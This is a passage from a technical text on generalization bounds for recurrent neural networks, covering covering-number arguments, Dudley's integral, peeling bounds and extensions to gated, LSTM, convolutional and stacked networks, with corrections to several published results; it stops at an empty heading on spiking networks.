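When only the Frobenius norm is limited, the volume count is smaller than the sparsification count at every useful scale, $\eta \le B$. Dividing both logarithms by $q$ and writing $r = B/\eta$ leaves $\log(1 + 2r)$ for volume and $r^2 \log(2q)$ for sparsification. At $r = 1$ these are $\log 3$ and $\log(2q)$, and the gap widens as $r$ grows. For a $64 \times 64$ matrix and $r = 10$, they are 3.0 and 901.

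Sparsification can give a smaller count than the volume argument when the absolute values of the entries sum to much less than $\sqrt{q}\,B$. For example, a $64 \times 64$ permutation matrix has Frobenius norm 8 and entries summing to 64, whereas $\sqrt{q}\,B = 512$. Consider the class of all matrices with Frobenius norm at most 8 and absolute sum at most 64. At $\eta = 4$ the logarithm of the count is about 2,300 by sparsification and 6,600 by volume. At $\eta = 1$ it is 36,900 by sparsification and 11,600 by volume, and the two counts are equal near $\eta = 2$. A recurrent network needs a far finer cover, since with $L_U = 780$ an output accuracy of 0.1 requires $\eta \approx 0.00004$.

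A bound on the (2,1) norm, the sum of the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's columns, also limits the entries. If this norm is at most $\lambda$ and the columns have $d_h$ entries, the absolute sum is at most $\sqrt{d_h}\,\lambda$, so the logarithm of the count is $d_h \lambda^2 \log(2q)/\eta^2$. Chen and colleagues state this cover without the factor $d_h$, which cannot be right. Matrices with a single nonzero column of length at most $\lambda$ form a $d_h$-dimensional ball, and covering that ball at scale $\lambda/2$ takes at least $2^{d_h}$ members. At width 128 the logarithm of this number is 89, but their formula gives only 42. The error comes from using 1 as the norm of the identity matrix in a lemma that requires its Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{d_h}$.

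With the factor restored, the (2,1) norm brings no gain for the network they trained. Its $U$ has a (2,1) norm of 154.5, almost exactly $\sqrt{128}$ times its Frobenius norm of 13.68, which happens when all columns have nearly the same length.

### Dudley's integral

A single cover bounds the Rademacher complexity by $\epsilon + \sqrt{2 \log N(\epsilon)/n}$. This bound is already of order $\sqrt{p \log n / n}$ with the volume count and $\epsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$. But the sparsification count makes the second term proportional to $1/(\epsilon\sqrt{n})$, so the best choice of $\epsilon$ gives a rate of only $n^{-1/4}$. Dudley's integral improves this rate to $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

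Let $G$ be a class of functions with values between 0 and 1, and measure the distance between two functions by the root-mean-square difference of their values on the $n$ training sequences. Then

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(G) \le \inf_{0 < \alpha \le 1} \left( 4\alpha + \frac{12}{\sqrt{n}} \int_{\alpha}^{1} \sqrt{\log N(G, \epsilon)}\; d\epsilon \right).$$

The proof takes covers at scales $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac14, \ldots$. One function suffices at scale 1, since no two functions in the class are farther apart than that. The proof approximates any other target function by starting from this one and moving to the target's nearest neighbour in each finer cover in turn. The step into the cover at scale $\epsilon_k$ goes from a function within $2\epsilon_k$ of the target to one within $\epsilon_k$, so its length is at most $3\epsilon_k$. There are at most $N(\epsilon_k)^2$ such steps, one for each pair of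 neighbours. Massart's lemma, scaled to vectors of this length, bounds their contribution by $6\epsilon_k \sqrt{\log N(\epsilon_k)/n}$, where the factor $\epsilon_k$ limits the effect of the larger covers at fine scales. The sum over the scales is at most the integral, and $4\alpha$ accounts for stopping at a finite scale.

For the ramp loss, Bartlett and colleagues show that the margin changes by at most twice the change in the output, so the loss changes by at most $2/\gamma$ times as much. A cover of the networks at scale $\gamma\epsilon/2$ is therefore a cover of the losses at scale $\epsilon$. Write $a = 12\Lambda/\gamma$. The volume count then gives $\log N(\mathcal{L}, \epsilon) \le p \log(1 + a/\epsilon)$, and the integral converges even at $\alpha = 0$:

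$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{\log(1 + a/\epsilon)}\, d\epsilon \;\le\; \sqrt{\int_0^1 \log(1 + a/\epsilon)\, d\epsilon} \;\le\; \sqrt{1 + \log(1 + a)} .$$

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The inner integral equals $\log(1+a) + a\log(1 + 1/a)$, and the last term is at most 1. Inserting the result into the standard inequality gives the assembled bound. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every network in the class satisfies

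$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + 24 \sqrt{\frac{p\,\big(1 + \log(1 + 12\Lambda/\gamma)\big)}{n}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Chen and colleagues instead apply the integral to the margins before the ramp loss caps them at 1, so their bound has an extra factor of the largest possible output divided by $\gamma$.

With the sparsification count, the integrand is a constant divided by $\epsilon$, whose integral from $\alpha$ to 1 is that constant times $\log(1/\alpha)$. Taking $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{n}$ gives

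$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal{L}) \le \frac{4}{\sqrt n} + \frac{36\,\Lambda \sqrt{p \log(2q)}\; \log n}{\gamma \sqrt n} .$$

Both bounds contain $\sqrt{p}$, which is close to $d_h$ for wide networks. Width can also enter through the norm limits, since $B_U$ must be at least $\sqrt{d_h}$ to admit orthogonal matrices. This adds another factor of $\sqrt{d_h}$ to the sparsification bound, for a total of $d_h^{3/2}$, but changes only a logarithm in the volume bound.

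### The scale of distance

Both covers of the networks guarantee that outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every input sequence. The integral above uses a distance averaged over the sample, so these covers can be used in it unchanged. Bartlett and colleagues instead measure distance by the square root of the *sum* of the squared differences. If $n$ values each differ by up to $\epsilon$, that distance can be as large as $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 sequences, a cover within 0.01 on every sequence is therefore a cover within 1 in the summed norm. Their integral has a factor of $12/n$ instead of $12/\sqrt{n}$ and an upper limit of $\sqrt{n}$, so the two forms agree once $\epsilon$ is rescaled by $\sqrt{n}$.

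Cheng and colleagues put a per-sequence cover into the summed form without converting it. This omits a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ from the cover, so they report a complexity of order $\log n / n$ instead of $\log n/\sqrt{n}$. Chen and colleagues omit the same conversion, but their volume count depends on the scale only through a logarithm, so the correction adds a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ inside the logarithm and does not change the rate.

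### Why the complexity cannot fall faster than 1/√n

The class $\{f, -f\}$ already gave a lower limit of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for single-output networks. The same limit holds for almost any class of functions, however small the norms. Suppose a class contains two functions $g$ and $g'$, and let $\Delta_i = g(s_i) - g'(s_i)$ be their difference on the $i$-th training example. The supremum over the class is at least the larger of the two signed averages. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the absolute value of their difference, and the sum has mean zero here. So

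$$\mathfrak{R}_S(G) \ge \frac{1}{2n}\, \mathbb{E}\,|Z|, \qquad Z = \sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i \Delta_i .$$

Khintchine's inequality says that $\mathbb{E}|Z|$ is at least a constant times $\|\Delta\|$, the square root of $\sum_i \Delta_i^2$. To prove it, compute two moments. Products of distinct random signs average to zero, so $\mathbb{E} Z^2 = \|\Delta\|^2$. In the fourth moment only the terms with paired signs survive:

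$$\mathbb{E} Z^4 = \sum_i \Delta_i^4 + 3 \sum_{i \ne j} \Delta_i^2 \Delta_j^2 \;\le\; 3\,\|\Delta\|^4 .$$

Hölder's inequality gives $\mathbb{E} Z^2 \le (\mathbb{E}|Z|)^{2/3} (\mathbb{E} Z^4)^{1/3}$. Solving for the first moment,

$$\mathbb{E}|Z| \ge \frac{(\mathbb{E} Z^2)^{3/2}}{(\mathbb{E} Z^4)^{1/2}} \ge \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sqrt 3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathfrak{R}_S(G) \ge \frac{D}{2\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{n}},$$

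where $D = \|\Delta\|/\sqrt{n}$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two functions on the sample. As the sample grows, $D$ settles at the root-mean-square difference under the data distribution. That is positive unless the two functions agree on practically all data. (If they differ on a single training example, $D$ itself shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the lower limit is only of order $1/n$.)

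The argument applies directly to losses. If the losses of two networks differ by 0.5 in root mean square, the complexity is at least 0.0014 at $n = 10{,}000$. For any such pair, an upper bound of $C \log n/n$, with $C$ independent of $n$, eventually falls below this lower limit as $n$ grows.

### A network with 7,936 weights

Take inputs with $d_x = 50$ coordinates, hidden width $d_h = 64$ and $d_y = 10$ classes. Then

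$$p = 64^2 + 64 \cdot 50 + 64 \cdot 10 = 4{,}096 + 3{,}200 + 640 = 7{,}936 .$$

Doubling the width to 128 multiplies $p$ by 3.03, to 24,064. The factor is less than 4 because only the recurrent matrix grows quadratically with width. Since the bound contains $\sqrt{p}$, it grows by a factor of about 1.74 for the same amount of data.

Let $\rho$, $B_x$, $M_W$, $M_V$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ all equal 1, and let $t = 40$, so that $L_U = 780$ as before. Let $B_U = \sqrt{d_h}$, the smallest value that admits the orthogonal matrices. At width 64, the largest of the three products is $\Lambda = 8 \times 780 = 6{,}240$. The complexity term of the assembled bound then falls to 1 at about 56 million sequences, and the bound is vacuous with fewer.

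Much of this comes from the constant 12 in Dudley's integral. A single cover at $\epsilon = 0.02$ has a constant of $\sqrt{2}$ and needs about a million sequences. Its bound includes a $\log n$ that the integral avoids, but in this example the integral would do better only for $n$ above $e^{1700}$. For the volume count, the integral therefore simplifies the formula but gives a worse numerical result.

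The table shows how many sequences are needed at different widths to bring the complexity term (twice the Rademacher complexity) down to 1. Each count uses a single cover, with $\epsilon = 0.02$ for volume and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the best choice, for sparsification.

| $d_h$ | $p$ | Volume | Sparsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2,944 | 0.38 million | $9 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 64 | 7,936 | 1.0 million | $5 \times 10^{16}$ |
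| 128 | 24,064 | 3.2 million | $4 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 256 | 80,896 | 11 million | $3 \times 10^{18}$ |

The volume argument requires between 128 and 138 sequences per weight at every width in the table. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.1 at width 64 increases this requirement by 19%, because $\Lambda$ appears inside a logarithm. The same change multiplies the sparsification requirement by nearly 300.

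### Feedforward bounds without explicit width

A count of weights looks like a poor measure of complexity for a network with more weights than training examples. For linear predictors $x \mapsto w \cdot x$, the complexity is at most $\|w\| B_x/\sqrt{n}$, regardless of how many coordinates $w$ has. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, prove a bound of the same kind for deep networks. For ReLU networks with one output, $D$ weight matrices and Frobenius limits $B_1, \dots, B_D$,

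$$\mathfrak{R}_S \le \frac{B_x \big(\sqrt{2 D \log 2} + 1\big) \prod_{j=1}^{D} B_j}{\sqrt n} .$$

No width appears. The method, called layer peeling, bounds the complexity of a network by that of the same network with its last layer removed, and repeats this down to the input. At each layer the quantity to control is the length of the vector $\sum_i \varepsilon_i\, \sigma(A f(x_i))$, where $A$ is the layer's matrix and $f$ is the network below it. ReLU is positive-homogeneous, meaning that scaling its input by a positive number scales its output equally. The length of each row $w_j$ of $A$ can therefore move outside $\sigma$, and the squared length of the vector becomes

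$$\sum_j \|w_j\|^2 \Big( \sum_i \varepsilon_i\, \sigma\big(\bar w_j \cdot f(x_i)\big) \Big)^2, \qquad \bar w_j = \frac{w_j}{\|w_j\|} .$$

This is a weighted sum whose weights $\|w_j\|^2$ add up to at most the squared Frobenius limit. It is largest when a single row has all the weight, so the worst case is a layer with one active unit, however wide the layer is.

Removing the activation function multiplies the bound by 2 at each layer, so an earlier peeling argument by Neyshabur and colleagues gave a bound with a factor of $2^D$ for $D$ layers. Golowich and colleagues apply the argument to the exponential of the complexity and take the logarithm at the end. The logarithm turns $2^D$ into a multiple of $D$, and tuning a free parameter reduces this to $\sqrt{D}$.

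The bound still contains the product of Frobenius norms. An unrolled recurrent network whose inputs after the first step are all zero is exactly a feedforward network with the matrices $W$, then $t - 1$ copies of $U$, then $V$, so the product becomes $B_W B_U^{t-1} B_V$. An orthogonal $U$ of width 64 has Frobenius norm 8, so over 40 steps the product contains the factor $8^{39}$, about $10^{35}$. The number of sequences needed grows with the square, $64^{39}$ or about $10^{70}$, so width enters the bound again as the base of an exponential. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, make this criticism of peeling bounds in general: $L$ matrices of rank $r$ with all nonzero singular values equal to 1 imply a sample size of order $r^L$. Repeating the same $U$ does not reduce the bound, because peeling takes the worst matrix for each layer separately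 and so also covers networks with 39 different recurrent matrices.

Peeling gives a much smaller bound than counting weights when the Frobenius norms are small. If $B_U$, $B_W$, $B_V$ and $B_x$ are all 1, the bound for this network is $8.5/\sqrt{n}$ at any width, or 0.085 for 10,000 sequences. But the squared singular values of $U$ then add up to at most 1, so $U$ can preserve at most one direction of the hidden state and must shrink all the others. If $U$ has 64 equal singular values, each is at most 1/8, and very little of an earlier hidden state remains after a few steps.

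Golowich and colleagues also remove the dependence on depth when the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms. In that case at least one matrix is close to rank one, and the network is nearly a shallow network followed by a function of a single number. With $t$ copies of one matrix $U$, the ratio of the products contains $(\|U\|_F/\|U\|_2)^{t-1}$. This factor stays bounded for long sequences only if $U$ is close to rank one.

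Other norms give different trade-offs. A second theorem by Golowich and colleagues limits the sum of absolute values in each row and does not need homogeneity, so it also covers tanh. A permutation matrix has absolute row sums of 1, so its powers cause no growth, but an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all $\pm 1/8$ has absolute row sums of 8, which leads to $8^{39}$ again.

Bartlett and colleagues also use sparsification, but they cover the product of a layer's input data and its weight matrix instead of the matrix itself. Each random draw then selects a column of the data, and the number of draws depends on the (2,1) norm and the total size of the data but not on the number of entries. As a result, width enters only through a logarithm, and the bound contains a product of spectral norms instead of Frobenius norms. For $t - 1$ copies of $U$, their complexity measure contains $(t-1)^{3/2}\,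 \|U^\top\|_{2,1}\, \|U\|_2^{t-2}$. With the orthogonal matrix of width 64 and 40 steps, this is about 15,600, because each of the 64 rows has length 1. The corresponding factor in the volume bound, which counts the shared weights once, is still smaller, at $\sqrt{p} = 89$.

Limiting spectral norms alone cannot remove the dependence on width. Golowich and colleagues construct inputs and a Lipschitz loss for which the complexity of a class with only spectral limits is at least of order $\sqrt{\text{width}/n}$ times the product of the norms. Beyond one layer, their construction needs an activation function that does not act on each coordinate separately. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) obtains a bound independent of width by limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, which for a recurrent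 network would mean limiting $B_W$ and $M_U$. The bound builds on a result for a simpler class, whose required sample size is exponential in $B^2/\epsilon^2$, where $B$ is the norm limit and $\epsilon$ the accuracy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ give $2^{100}$ examples.

Ledent and colleagues combine weight counting with norms in bounds that use the sum of the $s$-th powers of a matrix's singular values. This sum approaches the rank as $s$ goes to 0, and $s$ can differ from layer to layer. For matrices of rank $r$, small values of $s$ give a sample size of order width times $r$ times the squared depth. Low rank can also improve the volume argument, which counts a shared matrix only once. If $U$ is the product of a $64 \times 4$ and a $4 \times 64$ matrix, we can cover the 512 entries of the two factors instead of the 4,096 entries of $U$.

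## What the bounds assume about activation functions, gates and depth

Tanh and ReLU have been almost interchangeable in the derivations so far because both are 1-Lipschitz and map zero to zero, the only properties of an activation function that the volume argument uses. Other results also rely on boundedness, which holds for tanh but not ReLU, or on positive homogeneity, which holds for ReLU but not tanh.

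### Where the proofs use each property

Lipschitz continuity does most of the work, since without it there is no $\rho$ and so no growth factor $\beta$.

The condition $\sigma(0) = 0$ is used in only one line, at the start of the hidden-state bound, where it lets us subtract $\sigma(0)$ from $h_t$ without changing its value. The term $\sigma(0)$ cancels in the comparison of two networks, but that comparison uses the hidden-state bound and so depends on the condition indirectly.

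Chen and colleagues also assume that every coordinate of $\sigma$'s output is at most $b$ in absolute value. Cheng and colleagues omit this assumption from their main theorem so that it covers ReLU, and restore it in a corollary. Positive homogeneity matters only for layer peeling.

| Activation | $\rho$ | $\sigma(0)$ | $b$ | Positively homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
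| ReLU | 1 | 0 | none | yes |
| Leaky ReLU | 1 | 0 | none | yes |
| Logistic sigmoid | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | no |

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. The logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) uses the same two conditions for feedforward networks, assuming that the activation is Lipschitz and zero at zero, and gives ReLU and leaky ReLU as examples.

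The sigmoid does not satisfy the assumption $\sigma(0) = 0$ in Cheng and colleagues' corollary, although they name it as a bounded activation that suits the corollary. If all the network's weights are zero, the hidden-state bound $\rho M_W B_x c_t$ is 0, but every coordinate of the actual state is 1/2, so at width 64 the state's norm is 4.

### Repairing the bound for the sigmoid and for biases

Practical networks usually add a bias vector $\kappa$ inside the activation, so that $h_t = \sigma(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + \kappa)$. One calculation handles both the bias and a nonzero $\sigma(0)$. Let $\|\kappa\| \le B_\kappa$. The vector with $\sigma(0)$ in all $d_h$ coordinates has norm $|\sigma(0)|\sqrt{d_h}$, so

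$$\begin{aligned}
\|h_t\| &\le \|\sigma(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + \kappa) - \sigma(0)\| + |\sigma(0)|\sqrt{d_h} \\
&\le \beta\,\|h_{t-1}\| + J, \qquad J = \rho\,(M_W B_x + B_\kappa) + |\sigma(0)|\sqrt{d_h} .
\end{aligned}$$

This is the earlier recursion with $J$ in place of $\rho M_W B_x$, and the same induction gives $\|h_t\| \le J c_t$. The constants for the output become $L_V = J c_t$ and $L_U = \rho M_V J\, b_t$, while $L_W$ stays the same. The constant for the bias is $\rho M_V c_t$. The bias adds $d_h$ weights, which takes the network of width 64 from 7,936 weights to 8,000.

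For a sigmoid network of width 64 with $M_U = M_W = B_x = 1$ and no bias, the growth factor is 1/4, so $c_t$ never exceeds 4/3. But $J$ is $0.25 + 4 = 4.25$, which is 17 times its value without the correction. This factor of 17 adds at most 2.8 to a logarithm in the volume bound, but it can make the complexity term 17 times larger in the sparsification bound, where the Lipschitz constants multiply the result.

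The sigmoid's small Lipschitz constant looks like an advantage, since $\beta$ stays below 1 for any $M_U$ below 4. However, the sigmoid is a rescaled tanh: it equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh(z/2)$. Writing each state as $h_t = \tfrac12(\mathbf{1} + g_t)$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, gives

$$g_t = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac14 U g_{t-1} + \tfrac12 W x_t + \tfrac14 U \mathbf{1}\right).$$

A sigmoid network is equivalent to a tanh network with recurrent matrix $U/4$, a starting state of $-\mathbf{1}$ and an added bias. To imitate a tanh network with recurrent matrix $A$, the sigmoid network needs $U = 4A$, which cancels the gain from $\rho = 1/4$.

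### What a bounded activation changes

If every coordinate of the hidden state is at most $b$ in absolute value, the state's norm is at most $b\sqrt{d_h}$. Together with the earlier bound, for an activation with $\sigma(0) = 0$ and no bias,

$$\|h_t\| \le \min\{\, b\sqrt{d_h},\; \rho M_W B_x\, c_t \,\}.$$

The cap does not depend on the sequence length or on $M_U$. It is 8 for tanh at width 64. With $M_W B_x = 1$, the sum $c_t$ passes 8 after eight steps when $\beta = 1$ and after 15 when $\beta = 0.9$. For the network Chen and colleagues trained, which has width 128 and $\beta = 2.68$, the cap is 11.3, while $c_t$ is about $6 \times 10^{23}$.

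The cap does not stop the *difference* between two networks from growing. In the recursion for $D_t$, each step still multiplies the old difference by up to $\beta$ and adds up to $\rho\,\|U - U'\|\,\|h_{t-1}\|$. With the cap in place of $\|h_{t-1}\|$, the total effect of changing $U$ gives

$$L_U = \rho M_V\, b\sqrt{d_h}\; c_{t-1} .$$

The sum $b_t$ drops out, but $c_{t-1}$ remains and grows exponentially when $\beta > 1$. The constant $L_W = \rho B_x M_V c_t$ is unchanged because it does not depend on the size of the state.

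This growth can occur even in a tanh network with one hidden unit, recurrent weight 2, output weight 1 and an input of 1 followed by zeros. If the input weight is 0.000001, the state starts at about that value, roughly doubles at each step and settles at 0.96. If the input weight is −0.000001, the state settles at −0.96. Changing this one weight by two millionths therefore changes the output after 40 steps by 1.9. A useful bound on sensitivity must account for such cases, even though both states stay between −1 and 1.

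The volume argument still works despite this because the sensitivity appears only inside $\log(1 + 6\Lambda/\epsilon)$. For $\beta$ above 1, $\log c_t$ is about $t \log \beta$ plus a constant, so the logarithm of the cover's size grows linearly with sequence length and the complexity grows like $\sqrt{t}$. For the trained network, $\log c_t$ is about 55.

Chen and colleagues attribute this slow growth partly to the bounded hidden state. Their proof needs the cap on the hidden state because the largest possible output multiplies the whole bound, and the cap limits that output to $11.3\,M_V$. In the previous section's assembled bound, the output size appears only inside the logarithm, so the bound also grows at order $\sqrt{t}$ for a ReLU network with the same norm limits. With $M_W B_x = 1$, width 128, $\beta = 2.68$ and 56 steps, replacing tanh with ReLU makes $L_U$ about five times larger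 and adds 1.6 to the logarithm.

Boundedness is more useful for losses with no natural upper limit. Cross-entropy equals $\log K$ when all outputs are zero, and Cheng and colleagues show that it changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the change in the outputs. A tanh network of width 64 with $M_V = 1$ and ten classes therefore has a cross-entropy of at most $2.3 + 8\sqrt2 = 13.6$. This requires no separate assumption about the outputs, but the last term of the standard inequality becomes 13.6 times as large as for the ramp loss.

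In their corollary for bounded activations, Cheng and colleagues replace the hidden-state bound with a cap throughout their formula, including in $L_U$ and $L_W$, the terms for sensitivity to $U$ and $W$. They conclude that the result no longer grows rapidly with $t$, but the recursion justifies the replacement only for the hidden state itself. Both sensitivity terms are multipliers in a sparsification bound, so the exponential factor remains when $\beta$ is above 1.

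### Gated networks

A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that controls how much of the old state a network keeps or how much new information it lets in. In the simplest version the gates are two constants $\mu$ and $\nu$:

$$h_t = \mu\,\sigma(U h_{t-1} + W x_t) + \nu\, h_{t-1} .$$

*FastGRNN* (2019) calls this network FastRNN and bounds its Rademacher complexity when the Frobenius norms of its weight matrices are limited. Repeating the hidden-state argument gives a growth factor of $\nu + \mu\beta$. If $\mu = 1/56$ and $\nu = 1 - \mu$, a recurrent matrix of spectral norm 2.68 gives a growth factor of only 1.03, and the hidden state is at most $2.5\,\rho M_W B_x$ over 56 steps. This reduction is reliable because $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the same for every input, so the definition of the class can limit them.

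In most gated networks the gates depend on the data. The minimal gated unit has one vector of gates, $r_t$, with a separate gate for each hidden unit:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \mathrm{sigmoid}(U_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t), \\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh\big(U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W x_t\big), \\
h_t &= (1 - r_t) \odot h_{t-1} + r_t \odot \tilde h_t .
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Each coordinate of $h_t$ is a weighted average of its old value and a number between −1 and 1, so the cap $\sqrt{d_h}$ applies. Chen and colleagues show that the growth factor for the hidden state is at most the largest value over the steps of

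$$1 - r_{\min} + M_U\, r_{\max}^2 ,$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gates at that step. The first part comes from the old state that the unit keeps. The second has two factors of $r_{\max}$ because the gate acts once on the way into $U$ and once on the way out.

Chen and colleagues credit the extra decay factors from the gates with reducing the dependence on width and length. If $M_U = 2.68$ and every gate is 0.2, the growth factor is $0.8 + 0.2^2 \times 2.68 = 0.91$. But gates are useful largely because they can differ, so that some units store old information while others take in new. If one gate is 0.1 and another is 0.9, the growth factor is $0.9 + 0.9^2 \times 2.68 = 3.07$, which is more than the 2.68 of an ungated network.

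The formula also contains gate values, which depend on training and the data, whereas the limits that define a class must be fixed in advance. Norm limits on $U_r$ and $W_r$ imply limits on the gates. If the gate weights are close to zero, all gates are close to 1/2 and the growth factor is about $0.5 + M_U/4$, which is below 1 for any $M_U$ below 2. If the limits allow the sigmoid's argument to range from −1 to 1, the gates can range from 0.27 to 0.73, and $M_U$ must be below 0.50 to guarantee a growth factor below 1. With large gate weights, the bound on the growth factor approaches $1 + M_U$.

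Even in the best case, the gain over the cap is small. For $M_U = 2.68$, the factor is lowest when all gates are 0.19. Chen and colleagues' bound then levels off at $10.7\,M_W B_x$, compared with a cap of 11.3 at width 128. Most of the benefit disappears because they drop a factor of $r_{\max}$ from the input term, and keeping it would lower the limit to $2\,M_W B_x$.

Gates also increase the sensitivity to the weights, because a small change in the state now alters the gates. The growth factor for differences is $\theta$, which exceeds the growth factor for the state by $2M_{U_r} + M_{U_r} M_U$, where $M_{U_r}$ bounds the spectral norm of $U_r$. Using the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant of 1/4 instead of 1 would divide this excess by four. As with the vanilla network, $\theta$ appears in the bound only inside a logarithm.

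### The LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has a second state vector, the cell state $k_t$, and three vectors of gates. The forget gate $g_t$ controls how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate $r_t$ how much new information enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much the rest of the network receives:

$$k_t = g_t \odot k_{t-1} + r_t \odot \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(k_t) .$$

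For an LSTM, the growth factor that Chen and colleagues obtain is the largest value of $g_{\max} + M_U\, r_{\max}\, o_{\max}$. If the LSTM remembers over long spans, $g_{\max}$ is close to 1, so the second term must be small to keep the growth factor below 1. With a forget gate of 0.95 and $M_U = 2.68$, the product of the other two gates, $r_{\max}\, o_{\max}$, must stay below 0.019.

The theorem requires "properly normalized" weights for the output gate but gives no numerical condition. The proof assumes that $U_o$, the output gate's recurrent matrix, has only a small effect when comparing two hidden states. It also assumes that each coordinate of the cell state is at most 1, which the equations do not guarantee. If the forget and input gates are both 0.9 and the new information stays near 1, a coordinate approaches 9. With both gates near 1, it can approach $t$ after $t$ steps.

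Both gaps look fixable with a moderate loosening of the bound. A proof could track the differences in $h_t$ and $k_t$ together instead of neglecting one of them. It could also allow cell values up to $t$, which would make $\theta$ grow in proportion to $t$ and the logarithm of the cover's size grow like $t \log t$ instead of $t$.

Gates add weights too. With $d_x = 50$, $d_h = 64$ and $d_y = 10$, a vanilla network has 7,936 weights, a minimal gated unit has 15,232 and an LSTM has 29,824. The factor $\sqrt p$ is therefore 1.39 times as large for the minimal gated unit as for the vanilla network, and 1.94 times as large for the LSTM. For the ramp loss, where the size of the state matters only inside the logarithm, the volume bound is therefore likely to be worse for a gated network than for a vanilla one of the same width. Gates can still be useful in practice, because they help networks fit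 long-range patterns and so lower the training error. Cheng and colleagues leave the effect of gating on Rademacher complexity to future work.

### Convolutional recurrent networks

A convolution slides a short filter along a vector and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a few weights can replace a large matrix. Chen and colleagues analyse a recurrent network in which each of the three matrices becomes a set of $k$ filters of length $k$, followed by an average over the $k$ results. The network has at most $3k^2$ weights (75 for $k = 5$), regardless of the width of its hidden state.

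The bound holds when the filters in each set are orthogonal with norm $1/\sqrt k$ and the activation is 1-Lipschitz, bounded and zero at zero. It is of order $kt/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ up to logarithmic factors, and width appears only in those factors. The factor $k$ is the square root of the number of weights, and the factor $t$ arises because the growth factor is 1.

The assumptions are stronger than this result suggests. The averaging happens before the activation, and the average of $k$ convolutions is a single convolution with the average filter, so each set of $k^2$ weights acts as only $k$ weights. The average of $k$ orthogonal filters of norm $1/\sqrt k$ has norm $1/k$, and convolving with it stretches a vector by at most $1/\sqrt k$. The proof does not account for this smaller factor because it takes the norm of the averaging matrix to be 1 instead of $1/\sqrt k$.

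With $k = 5$ the growth factor is at most 0.45 and $c_t$ never exceeds 1.8, so the factor $t$ is unnecessary. The same contraction means that ten further steps reduce an input's influence by a factor of at least 3,125. A practical convolutional network would normally keep the $k$ results as separate channels. That design retains the saving from shared weights, but its growth factor is not necessarily below 1.

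### Stacked layers

The depth of a recurrent network can mean the number of unrolled steps, which all share the same weights, or the number of stacked layers. Stacking means feeding the hidden states of one recurrent layer into another as its inputs, and each new layer brings its own matrices. For layers $l = 1, \dots, L$,

$$h^{(l)}_t = \sigma\big(U_l h^{(l)}_{t-1} + W_l h^{(l-1)}_t\big), \qquad h^{(0)}_t = x_t, \qquad y_t = V h^{(L)}_t .$$

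The hidden-state bound extends one layer at a time. Let $c^{(l)}_t$ be the sum $c_t$ computed with the growth factor of layer $l$. The first layer's states satisfy $\|h^{(1)}_t\| \le \rho M_{W_1} B_x\, c^{(1)}_t$. This limit never decreases with $t$, so it also covers all earlier steps, and it can take the place of $B_x$ in the bound for the second layer. Repeating the substitution gives

$$\|h^{(L)}_t\| \le B_x \prod_{l=1}^{L} \rho M_{W_l}\, c^{(l)}_t .$$

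For three layers with $\beta = 0.9$ and all other constants equal to 1, each factor is 9.85 after 40 steps, and the product is 956. The product approaches 1,000 for long sequences, compared with 10 for a single layer. Stability in each layer keeps the bound independent of sequence length, but the bound still grows exponentially with the number of layers.

If a single recurrent step applies three matrices of norm 0.9 in sequence, the growth factor is only 0.73 and $c_t$ never exceeds 3.7. But in a stack, each layer sums its own past inputs, so each can multiply the signal by up to 10.

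The product is close to the best possible bound when $\beta$ is below 1 and the sequence is long. In a stack of three single-unit ReLU layers, the $m$ steps since an input arrived can be divided among the layers in $(m+1)(m+2)/2$ ways, each contributing $\beta^m$. Over 40 steps, these contributions sum to 805 at $\beta = 0.9$, not far below the product of 956. At $\beta = 1$, the exact worst case is 11,480 and the product is 64,000. The product is larger because it counts the full 40 steps for every layer, when the layers actually have to share them.

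A tanh network avoids the product because the cap $b\sqrt{d_h}$ holds in every layer, but the sensitivities still multiply across layers. In the uncapped example, the Lipschitz constant with respect to any one of the three recurrent matrices is $b_t c_t^2$, or about 8,900, compared with 92 for a single layer.

The additional weights increase the required number of sequences more than this growth does. At width 64, three layers have 24,320 weights, about as many as a single layer of width 128. With a single volume cover at $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.9$, reducing the complexity term to 1 takes about 3.9 million sequences for three layers and 0.9 million for one. The number of weights accounts for a factor of 3.1 in this increase, and the logarithm for a factor of 1.4.

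*Interpretable Deep Recurrent Neural Networks via Unfolding Reweighted $\ell_1$-$\ell_1$ Minimization* (2020) is also motivated by concern about the additional weights. It derives Rademacher bounds for a stacked network built from the steps of an optimisation algorithm and compares them with bounds for other recurrent designs.

### Spiking networks

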